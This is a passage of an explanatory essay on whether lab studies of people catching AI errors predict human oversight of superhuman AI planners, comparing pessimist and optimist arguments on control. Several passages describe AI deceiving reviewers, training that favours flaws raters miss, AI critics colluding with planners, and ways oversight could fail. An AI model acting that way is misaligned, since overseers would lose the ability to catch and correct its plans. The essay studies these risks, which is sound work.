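# Do laboratory studies of human error detection predict how well people could oversee superhuman planners?

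## What the studies measure and what a forecast would need

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that one or more people check what an AI system produces and can reject it. For example, a programmer reads an AI agent's code before merging it, or an editor reads a machine-written article before publishing it. Researchers have run many experiments on how well such checking works, usually by giving people AI output that contains errors and counting how many they notice.

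AI systems may eventually write plans, such as for a factory or a drug programme, that no human expert could have written, and people would still have to approve or reject them. Nobody can yet test how well people would do this. Any forecast has to start from existing experiments, and it is far from obvious how well their results would predict it.

### Plans, planners and reviewers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes planning, roughly, as connecting actions to an objective and to their expected consequences, and separates it from execution. A language model can produce a whole plan in one response, but carrying it out takes further machinery that performs a step, observes the result and picks the next step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a related distinction. A language model that completes a prompt for an excellent business plan only generates a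 plan, whereas the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero plan in order to choose their own next move. In the business case, a person can intervene before the plan is carried out.

A superhuman planner is an AI system whose plans in some domain are better than any human expert could produce. Chess programs reached that level long ago in one narrow domain. Such a planner could still make mistakes, such as misjudging a supplier or a chemical reaction, and it could write an excellent plan for an objective slightly different from the one people had in mind. The reviewer is the person or committee that decides whether to accept the plan.

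Some proposals for using very capable AI rely heavily on checking plans before they are carried out. Eric Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests an "open agency" that splits the work among separate systems. Generative models write competing plans on request, independent critics help to compare and select them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a schedule and a budget. People guide the process throughout. Drexler has in mind long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. The plans have to be written in a form that other agents can act on, so people can read them too, though he admits some caveats. He thinks a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But writing the plans out gives little protection if the people and critics choosing among them cannot tell a sound plan from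 a flawed one.

### The anatomy of a detection study

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of the usual experimental design. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their own Python as intermediate, each worked through six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Two functions were correct. Two contained an error that made the visible checks fail, with a comment pointing to the fault. The other two passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. These silent defects were planted flaws, errors that researchers insert so that they know the right verdict in advance.

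Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Even so, they found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable outcomes, about 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

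In that score, a participant who suspected a defect but could not repair it counted as a failure, so people may have noticed somewhat more than 39% of the defects.

Other studies vary the participants, material, time limit, answer key and score. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, hired ten people through a data-labelling company to answer multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. The design was a relaxed form of sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then check how well they did. One set of questions was about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes per question. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The study measured accuracy, using answer keys from existing datasets. On the story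 questions, people got 49% right alone and 77% with the chatbot, while the chatbot alone got at most 67%. A study like this measures the accuracy of final answers, which is related to how well people catch errors but is not the same thing.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an even shorter experiment. After exclusions, 290 participants recruited online in Britain each made 20 judgements about word puzzles. The median participant finished in 35 minutes.

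### Counting misses and false alarms

The scores in this literature are based on a few quantities. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 plans, of which 10 are flawed. Prevalence, the share of reviewed outputs that are flawed, is 10%. The reviewer rejects 7 of the flawed plans, so the detection rate is 70%. The 3 flawed plans the reviewer accepts are misses. (Some papers call a miss a false positive because they treat acceptance as the positive verdict.) The reviewer also rejects 9 of the 90 sound plans, so the false alarm rate is 10%.

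Overall accuracy is a poor summary of this performance. The reviewer judged 88 of the 100 plans correctly, but a reviewer who approved all of them without reading any would have judged 90 correctly.

More subtly, the detection rate mixes up ability and caution. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how people and instruments pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a way to think about people checking AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as a signal detection task.

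In this model, each plan arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed plans arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound plans look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects every plan above it. The reviewer's ability is how far apart the two groups are in suspicion, and their caution is how low they set the threshold.

The standard measure of ability is

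d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the detection rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the reviewer above, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is about 1.8. A reviewer who rejected plans by coin toss would score zero. A companion measure, the criterion c, locates the threshold. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, which here gives 0.38. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting.

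A reviewer's threshold for rejecting projects can change while their ability to tell good projects from bad ones stays the same. Pressure to stop holding up good projects could lead the reviewer to demand stronger grounds for rejection, while a scandal could lead them to accept weaker grounds.

| Reviewer's habit | Flawed plans caught (of 10) | Sound plans rejected (of 90) | Right verdicts (of 100) | d' |
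|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 9 | 88 | 1.8 |
| Reluctant to reject | 4 | 2 | 92 | 1.8 |
| Quick to reject | 9 | 27 | 72 | 1.8 |

The reluctant reviewer misses twice as many flawed plans as before, six instead of three, and has not become any worse at telling good from bad. Accuracy has even gone up. (The calculation assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for both groups, which is an approximation. And ten flawed plans make for a shaky estimate: with one more catch the original d' would have been 2.1, with one fewer 1.5.)

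Benk and Miller found this kind of threshold shift in an experiment where participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who saw an AI recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than people who worked without AI, but d' did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on where they set the threshold. The participants were laypeople doing puzzles, so the paper's conclusion that experts are just as susceptible needs to be tested on experts.

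Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift towards rejection among AI reviewers. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught nearly every error whatever else they saw, so the catch rate alone would have hidden the change in how they treated correct recommendations. When a recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully someone had checked it, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to 96%.

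So a count such as 28 of 71 does not show how able the participants were without a false-alarm rate. A forecast about superhuman planners also needs to estimate both how different sound and flawed plans will look to the reviewer and how suspicious the reviewer must be before rejecting a plan. These can change for unrelated reasons. A cleverer planner mainly affects how different the plans look, while deadlines or long runs of sound plans may mainly affect the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a plan.

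### From the laboratory to the target

Even a perfectly measured d' describes performance only in the study that produced it. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, materials, settings and outcomes. It depends on the particular target to which the result is applied, and the target here, human oversight of superhuman planners, is unusually far from the conditions studied.

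| | Typical detection study | Review of a superhuman planner |
|---|---|---|
| People | Online workers, contractors or volunteers of mixed skill, mostly alone | Probably specialists, perhaps in teams with AI help, all of them worse planners than the system |
| Materials | A short answer, one function, a puzzle; a competent person with enough time could find the flaw | Long plans with many interacting steps; some flaws may have survived because reviewers tend to approve them |
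| Setting | A session of minutes or hours, little at stake, plenty of flaws, sometimes quick feedback | A standing job with real consequences; flaws may be rare, and feedback late or absent |
| Outcome | Agreement with an answer key | Whether the accepted plans work without serious harm |

Researchers can correct for some of these gaps. The Python experiment included programmers at several skill levels. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Someone forecasting how a team of advanced programmers would do could therefore use the 57% figure, but cautiously, because it rests on seven people.

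Reweighting a study's participants can't correct for the capability gap, the difference in skill between the system and its reviewer. Bowman and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which experts still beat the model, since the design needs someone who knows more than the model. None of their participants therefore reviewed a system better than every expert. A forecast for that case needs an assumption about why reviewers fail and how the reasons change as the gap widens.

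The AI output shown to participants is often less like that of a real AI than it appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI advice, found that seven of the studies it covered, about a third, used a simulated AI instead of a working one. According to the review, a lack of uniform evaluation also limits how well results generalize across tasks and levels of expertise. Benk and Miller used real GPT-4 output, but prepared it in advance and adjusted it to be right 70% of the time.

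Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons why their results did not justify relying on a simple chat with a model to oversee more capable systems. One was that participants learned the correct answer after every question, which no one supervising a superior system could count on. Another was that they had dropped the two best unaided performers, because those two outscored the model and the study assumed that participants lacked something the model had. They also noted that participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims and gave wrong answers with high confidence.

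### Level, direction and mechanism

How much these differences matter depends on what one wants to predict. The most ambitious forecast gives a failure rate, for instance that reviewers will miss 60% of flawed plans. A more modest one is that some change will raise or lower the number of misses. A forecaster can also start from an explanation of why reviewers fail and ask whether the same cause will operate in the new situation.

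Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that most laboratory studies are meant to establish only the direction of an effect. They use a framework from Armin Falk and James Heckman in which an outcome Y is a function of several causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, … Xₙ). An experiment varies X₁ and holds the rest fixed. For the size of the effect to carry over to a setting where the other causes take different values, the influence of X₁ must be separable from theirs and Y must be linear in X₁, which are strong requirements. For the direction to carry over, Y only has to move consistently one way as X₁ increases, and the other causes must not reverse the relationship.

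Kessler and Vesterlund use the example of the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner of an auction to be a bidder who overestimated the prize. In experiments with students, adding bidders raised the seller's revenue. They expect that it would also raise revenue with oil company executives, but by a different amount.

By that standard, the 39% figure in the Python study seems unstable even within the laboratory. The share of silent defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% to 75% across individual tasks. It also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. A figure that varies this much from one small function to another should not be applied to the plan for a drug programme.

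The direction of the skill effect seems more reliable, at least for flaws that programming knowledge helps to expose. Participants in the study readily identified faulty code when a check failed in front of them but often missed it when the checks passed. This may be because many waited for a visible sign of trouble before looking closely. Whatever the exact rate in Python, a reviewer who examined plans this way would struggle to catch any flaw that gives no sign before execution.

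A forecast of an effect's direction can also be wrong. It holds only if nothing else reverses the relationship, which is less certain when the system is far more capable than its reviewer. For example, fuller explanations might help people find an ordinary slip but make them more likely to accept a flaw that comes with a persuasive explanation.

People hold three views on what the studies imply for superhuman planners. The first is that the measured failure rates understate the risk, because a planner far more capable than its reviewers could produce flaws much harder to see than any in the experiments. The second is that the rates overstate the risk, because real reviewers would have expertise, time, tools and motives that most participants lacked. The third is that the rates do not transfer, because the studies differ from oversight of superhuman planners in so many ways that nobody can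 tell whether the rates are too high or too low.

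## The case that laboratory failure rates understate the risk

People who think the laboratory figures are too optimistic worry that reviewers might miss a larger share of the flaws in a superhuman planner's work than participants miss in experiments. They also argue that even if the share stayed the same, a miss rate that sounds tolerable could let a disastrous plan through, because a planner in regular use would submit a great many plans.

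Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Reviewers in today's experiments still know things that the system does not, or could find them out.
2. Most of the flaws they look for did not survive a process that favours whatever reviewers approve.
3. A superhuman planner would act many times.
4. Accepting one catastrophic plan may be enough to cause permanent harm.

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth have written influential arguments for this kind of pessimism. Both asked whether people could safely hand AI systems work that people cannot do themselves, especially alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Neither was writing about detection experiments.

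### Checking a plan that nobody could have written

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Several of the reasons concern how hard it is to check an AI's plans. An AI smarter than its reviewers in some domain will search through options they never consider, and its proposals take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. If people could not have come up with a plan themselves, it probably depends on knowledge the AI has and they lack, so they cannot trace all its results.

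Yudkowsky concludes that if people can fully understand what an AI's plan will do before anyone carries it out, the AI must be much weaker than people in that domain. He compares the problem to showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they do not know.

This argument is about certainty, but reviewers can be useful without being certain. A committee that catches nine bad plans in ten is worth having even if it can never be sure about the tenth. It could also follow Drexler's advice and be quick to reject poorly explained plans. But if the best plans are good because they rely on facts the committee doesn't know, that policy would reject many of the plans that made the planner worth consulting. Participants in the Python study didn't face this problem, because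 each read one short function that a competent programmer could have written.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth reasons from hiring and shopping. The essay opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink, and the expert cannot make the client understand that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that anyone who gives an AI work they could not do themselves is in the client's position, and that their ignorance will usually limit the result more than anything else. Such a client cannot tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and often never finds out that the work was bad.

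Money doesn't help buyers who can't judge what they are paying for. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), Wentworth supposes that somebody knows how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos could easily pay, but he couldn't pick that person out from the thousands who wrongly claim to know. Ordinary products have a similar problem, because manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth writes that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, he would expect to find faults that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid.

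That title refers to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. In a critique beneath Wentworth's 2023 post, a reader adds that if this were mostly false, someone who had really solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone who had not. That seems too pessimistic about how ideas spread.

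Still, checking is sometimes harder than making. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that people who make something can stick to methods they understand, while people who check it must deal with whatever methods the maker used. Another commenter notes that a good reviewer will send back code that is too hard to follow. The danger is output that the reviewer misreads but feels sure about, as often happened with the silent defects in the Python study.

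Drexler's independent critics might help, since checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding the flaw unaided. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth describes a case where checking is no easier. A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the procedure is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord would need an enormous amount of background knowledge to judge between them, and testing the powder would mean mixing explosives by a recipe he doesn't understand.

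It is hard to say how often a reviewer would understand as little as the lord. Wentworth expects a client with partial understanding to do better than a client with none, which fits the effect of skill in the Python study. He also thinks people have a real chance of successfully handing most alignment research to AI, although he doesn't expect it to usually work.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth gives another reason to expect flaws to get harder to see. In his example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs, but they also write code that fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, has the same effect. It removes the flaws that raters notice and favours the ones they regularly overlook, even in a model far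 too weak to deceive anyone on purpose. If so, natural errors or planted flaws in experiments would be easier for reviewers to find than the flaws left by this kind of training.

### From a miss rate to a chance of disaster

The worry about repetition needs no assumption that planners will get better at fooling people. Suppose that 1% of plans are dangerous and that reviewers miss 20% of the dangerous ones. (Both rates are only illustrations. Participants in the Python study did much worse on silent defects.) The chance that a given plan is dangerous and reviewers accept it is 0.01 × 0.2, or one in 500. If the plans are independent of each other, the chance of accepting at least one dangerous plan in 1,000 is

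1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^1000 ≈ 0.86

On average, reviewers would accept two. The chance passes one half after about 350 plans. It depends heavily on the number of plans as well as on the miss rate:

| Share of dangerous plans missed | Chance of accepting at least one in 100 plans | In 1,000 plans | In 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.86 | over 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

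To bring the chance of approving any dangerous plan among 1,000 down to 5%, reviewers could miss only about 0.5% of the dangerous plans. A reviewer with a d' of 1.8, as in the earlier example, could reach that miss rate by caution alone, but would also reject about 78% of the sound plans. A planner that produced a tenth as many dangerous plans would reduce the risk as much as cutting the miss rate to a tenth.

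If there is no limit on the number of plans, even overseers who steadily improve may eventually accept a disastrous one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, notes that independent risks have to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of tries so far. Someone will eventually accept a disastrous plan if the risk from the nth plan falls in proportion to 1/n, but may never do so if it falls in proportion to 1/n².

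The chance of accepting at least one dangerous plan changes a lot if the flaws are correlated. Suppose that all of a planner's dangerous plans share one kind of flaw, and that there is an 80% chance that reviewers always catch it and a 20% chance that they never do. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the chance of accepting at least one dangerous plan in 1,000 falls from 0.86 to 0.20. Reviewers still accept two on average, because they accept about ten if they can't see the flaw. This kind of correlation therefore reduces the risk if the aim is to avoid even one catastrophe. But Yudkowsky and Wentworth would be unlikely to accept the 80% figure, because they have argued that a very capable system's flaws will tend to lie where people can't see them. If reviewers were certain to miss the flaw, the chance of accepting at least one dangerous plan would be close to 1.

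Correlation between the failures of safeguards clearly increases the risk. If two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous plans independently, and either can block a plan, together they miss only 4%, and the chance of missing at least one dangerous plan over 1,000 plans falls from 0.86 to 0.33. If they have the same blind spots, the second reviewer adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.86. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for safety techniques in general. Researchers increasingly combine imperfect techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails, but this gives much less protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

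The 0.86 figure also leaves out any learning from the dangerous plans that reviewers catch. If the first catch let developers remove the fault, disaster would happen only if reviewers missed the first dangerous plan, and the chance of that is 0.20. If each catch only halved the rate of dangerous plans, the chance of disaster would be about 0.50. Some accepted plans will also do harm that people can repair. If only one in ten of the accepted dangerous plans did permanent harm, the chance of at least one such plan among 1,000 would be 0.18, even with no learning.

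### Mistakes that people can undo

Most of the practical disagreement is about how much people can count on being able to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky fears what he calls the "first critical try", the first time people operate a system so capable that a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano agrees that people must get that try right, but he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it. He expects AI systems to improve gradually, so that developers keep training and studying them along the way. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising where less is at stake. When failures are spread out over time, people also have a better chance of noticing one and recovering before the next.

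Some developers have made this into a strategy. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers who can't prevent misalignment can still catch it and fix it. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects, in reply to Wentworth, that people also have some influence over how easily they can recover from mistakes. For example, a committee reviewing plans could approve only steps that it can reverse. If a new factory wastes material, its owners can stop the line after a tolerable loss, having learned something about the planner.

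Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability* that a project can be impossible to retry even though people can fix many of the small errors within it. Engineers could repair some faults in NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars by sending software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to help with its failing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact. A reviewer who relies on stopping a plan midway has a similar problem if the plan can damage whatever they would use to stop it.

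He also doubts that the important problems will appear in weaker systems in time. One such problem is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look safer than it is. *AGI Ruin* argues that if this deception emerges about midway through the sequence of problems with superhuman systems, around half of those problems will first arise after AIs have begun hiding things. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance and, once they have solved it, observe the other problems. But he concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force anyone to solve it until too late.

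One commenter on *Irretrievability* observes that everyone agrees people will learn something before the critical try, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. Another says that a system can go off course faster than people can correct it. The delay between accepting a plan and seeing its harm is therefore very important for review. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers of the American thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Nobody could undo this harm, but the designers learned of their mistake at once and could correct it before the next test.

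Other plans would give no such signal. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. It works as promised, so he shares the design. People later discover that they can easily turn it into a bomb, and by then he can't take the design back. He had never thought to ask about bombs, and testing how well the generator produced power would not have prompted him to.

His real-world example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people in ways that became clear only after decades of large-scale use. A cautious reviewer could have insisted on introducing it in stages, with a check after each one, but this would have worked only if the checks looked for the right harm and the stages lasted decades. With shorter stages, the reviewer would have seen smoother engines each time and kept approving it.

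## The case that laboratory failure rates overstate the risk

People who think laboratory failure rates overstate the risk argue that a reviewer can be much worse than a planner at planning and still be good enough at checking its plans. They also argue that experiments deprive people of most of what helps them check work in practice, such as time, colleagues and the right to send a bad proposal back.

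Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, has argued that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Drexler has described an arrangement that would let people use this difference. Both mainly want to get safe work out of advanced AI, so applying their arguments to detection rates takes an extra step.

### Judging work and producing it

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time evaluating their staff than the staff spend working, but he says promotions and firings would be essentially random if employers learned nothing from these evaluations.

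Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 hours in total to review. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time overall and 94% of the time on accepting the highest-rated papers. Leike thinks this is impressive for so little effort. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both could overlook the same flaw.

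Leike told 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for "a lot of tasks that we care about", but not for all tasks. Nutritional supplements are one exception. Buyers can't tell whether a pill contains what its label promises without laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market. Encryption is another exception. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given encrypted file contains one.

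He also gives the example of a signature, which is easier to write than to authenticate. When he used this example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone in the audience objected that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can verify one but it is hard to produce one without the secret key. So people can sometimes make work easy to check by changing the form in which they ask for it.

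### An answer that anyone can check

Suppose someone asks for two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633. The obvious method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, until the twenty-fourth prime, 89, gives 97. A person who already has the answer needs only one multiplication to check it. The difference grows with larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes, which are practically impossible to recover from their product but take a split second to check.

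The person checking doesn't need to trust the solver or know how it found the numbers. Even a deceptive superhuman solver couldn't pass off a wrong answer. In signal detection terms, the right and wrong answers don't overlap. A large capability gap therefore doesn't by itself make review fail.

A plan is this easy to check only if people can state the whole goal. The factoring problem leaves nothing out, but an order for a factory that makes 10,000 batteries a day omits things people care about, such as the river next to the factory. Reviewers must also be able to check each step and how the steps affect one another, and to see the plan's side effects before they approve it.

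Side effects make checking harder even in examples that look easy. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* observes that a team of engineers needs years to write a site like Instagram, while checking that it works is quick. But someone who checks the site by clicking through it won't notice if it leaks passwords.

### What experiments take away from reviewers

Compared with a serious approval process, a typical experiment handicaps its reviewers in several ways:

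- Few participants specialise in the subject, whereas a drug company can show a plan to toxicologists and statisticians.
- They have minutes for each judgement. An approval board could spend weeks on one plan.
- Often they can't test anything. The Python study was generous in letting people run the code. Reviewers of a factory plan could order a pilot line, or ask another laboratory to repeat a measurement.
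- They mostly work alone, with no colleague who might know the one fact that exposes the flaw.
- They have to judge the work as it stands, and can't insist on a simpler version.

Removing these handicaps would probably help reviewers find ordinary flaws, as the effect of skill in the Python study suggests. But laboratory reviewers also have some advantages. Bowman's participants, for example, saw the correct answer after every question.

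Overseers who can insist on a simpler version of a plan can succeed without repairing the original. In the Python study, a participant who distrusted a function but couldn't repair it counted as a failure, whereas an approval board that turned down a plan for the same reason would have done its job.

### Refusing plans that nobody can follow

If a reviewer has the right to refuse a plan without having found anything wrong with it, the planner has to write one the reviewer can follow. Otherwise the reviewer has to find the flaw, however obscure the plan is.

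Leike relies on this right in his proposal for AI-written research. In his example, an AI writes code that works only if a certain large number is prime. The AI has a hunch that it is, but can't give evidence. A second AI, helping with the review, points out that the evidence is missing, and people throw the code away. They are safe whether the hunch was right or the first AI was trying to sneak in a bug. If the first AI had used a statistical test for primes, people could have learned how the test works and accepted the result.

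This partly answers Yudkowsky's air conditioner example. A thirteenth-century reviewer could refuse the design until someone showed them, on a small scale, that gas warms when compressed and cools when it expands.

A made-up example shows how much refusal could achieve. Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, each with an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, and reviewers can follow 30% of the sound plans and 30% of the dangerous ones. They miss 5% of the dangerous plans they can follow and half of those they can't. For simplicity, assume they never reject a sound plan they have agreed to judge.

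| Policy | Dangerous plans accepted, on average | Sound plans accepted, on average | Chance of accepting at least one dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every plan | 3.65 | 990 | 0.97 |
| Refuse plans they can't follow | 0.15 | 297 | 0.14 |
| The same, but the planner rewrites half of the refused plans clearly | 0.33 | about 644 | 0.28 |

Some of this improvement comes from accepting fewer plans, but the accepted plans are also less likely to be dangerous. About one in 2,000 is dangerous under the second policy, compared with one in 270 under the first.

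The policy works only if reviewers know when they don't understand a plan. If they wrongly believed they could follow one in five of the obscure plans, and missed half of the dangerous ones among them, the 0.14 would rise to 0.57. This is a real worry because participants in the Python study were usually confident about the defective code they accepted.

Refusing plans also means losing good ones. In the example, reviewers lose 70% of the sound plans unless the planner can rewrite some of them, and the lost plans may include the best ones. Leike calls the extra burden of working safely with AI an "alignment tax". In the prime number case, the tax is having to run slower code or do the task without the AI. He thinks alignment research could tolerate quite a large tax, because an AI that does research inside a laboratory isn't competing in a market with less trustworthy systems. But a company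 that plans factories has competitors, and if they approve plans they don't understand and most of those plans turn out well, a careful company will find it hard to keep refusing such plans.

Leike also discusses an AI that can predict how a new drug will affect the body but can't explain why. If reviewers refuse the drug, patients may go without a good treatment. Human trials could reassure the reviewers about the drug's short-term effects, but wouldn't reveal side effects that take a very long time to appear.

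### Choosing among competing plans

People lose less by rejecting a plan when they have another to choose. Drexler notes in *The Open Agency Model* that an open agency would discard most of the plans its AI systems write. A discarded plan has no effect, because separate systems carry out only the plan that people choose.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler describes systems that monitor ongoing work and report to people, who can revise the plan. He thinks an open agency would work even with superintelligent systems in its roles. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, compares the arrangement to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no one person understood everything.

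If the comparison with the space programme holds, Yudkowsky asks too much when he wants people to understand everything a plan will do. But somebody understood each part of the space programme. A superhuman planner might write a plan with parts that nobody understands, and dividing the work among more people wouldn't fix that.

The AI critics might work with the planners to deceive people, but Drexler argues that people can make this very difficult. They can use many systems with different training and opposed objectives, limit communication between them, and ask each one isolated questions so that the systems can't build up cooperation over time. One critic that doesn't take part may be enough to expose the deception.

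This answer doesn't cover honest mistakes that all the systems share. A commenter on Leike's more recent essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Research done by one AI model, or by several closely related ones, would lose much of that protection.

A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* doubts that choosing among plans gives people much control. Picking one plan out of N conveys log₂ N bits about what they want. Even a choice among four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. The commenter recommends repeated feedback instead. A reviewer who can explain an objection and ask for a new version conveys far more than one who can only choose a plan.

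Another commenter asks who would oversee every machine in a plan to reverse ageing with nanotechnology. Someone else replies that people couldn't check terabytes of machine instructions, so other AI systems would have to. If so, human detection rates would matter mainly for the plan's goal and outline, and its safety would also depend on how many errors the AI reviewers caught.

### Where a plan differs from a proof

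A mathematical proof contains almost everything a reader needs to check it. If each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, the conclusion is true given the axioms, and a computer can check this. Drexler expects AI systems to write more and more software together with proofs about it. Such a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything people care about.

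A plan also depends on facts outside the document. The battery factory may need a supplier to deliver on time and a new coating to last for two years. Reviewers can test some of these assumptions separately, but the full test is carrying out the plan, which they have to decide whether to allow.

Leike raises the same problem with code. Reviewers who suspect a program could break out of its restrictions can't just run it to find out. He suggests it might then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. People reviewing a superhuman planner wouldn't have this option, since by definition they couldn't write a plan as good.

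Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks people have a good record of judging work they can test with experiments or formal methods, and a much worse one in areas such as philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue. He proposes automating the testable research first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest. A large plan usually contains both kinds of work. In a plan for a battery factory, for example, engineers can test the battery coating but not whether the company will want the factory in 20 years.

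In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful about the untestable part. They argue that where human judgement is systematically flawed, AI research will contain errors that nobody detects, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. People may also combine correct results into an overconfident overall assessment. Similarly, a board could misjudge a plan even after assessing every study in it correctly.

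Leike now puts clear limits on his optimism. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that people can still read and understand what today's models produce, and that many current methods won't work the same way once people can't. Anthropic's researchers spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. Leike therefore wants to build an AI only about as good as human alignment researchers, who could check its work because it is in their own field. That AI would then help work out how to align more capable systems.

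Carlsmith also focuses on AI at the level of top human experts. He doubts that a huge team of average online workers could judge a new piece of string theory, even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. He suggests that human string theorists might be just as poorly equipped to judge superhuman string theory.

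## The case that the rates do not transfer in either direction

Pessimists raise the measured miss rates when they apply them to superhuman planners, and optimists lower them. Other people doubt that anyone knows how to make the correction. In their view, the 39% miss rate from the Python study applies only to the 36 programmers, six small functions and one coding agent in that study. Reviewers of superhuman plans might do much better or much worse, and the figure can't be used to predict which.

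### The analogy behind a sandwiching study

In a sandwiching study, non-experts supervise a current model and experts check their work. The results help predict how well experts could supervise a much stronger model only if the two situations are similar. In the future case, the experts' judgments could be checked only against what actually happens.

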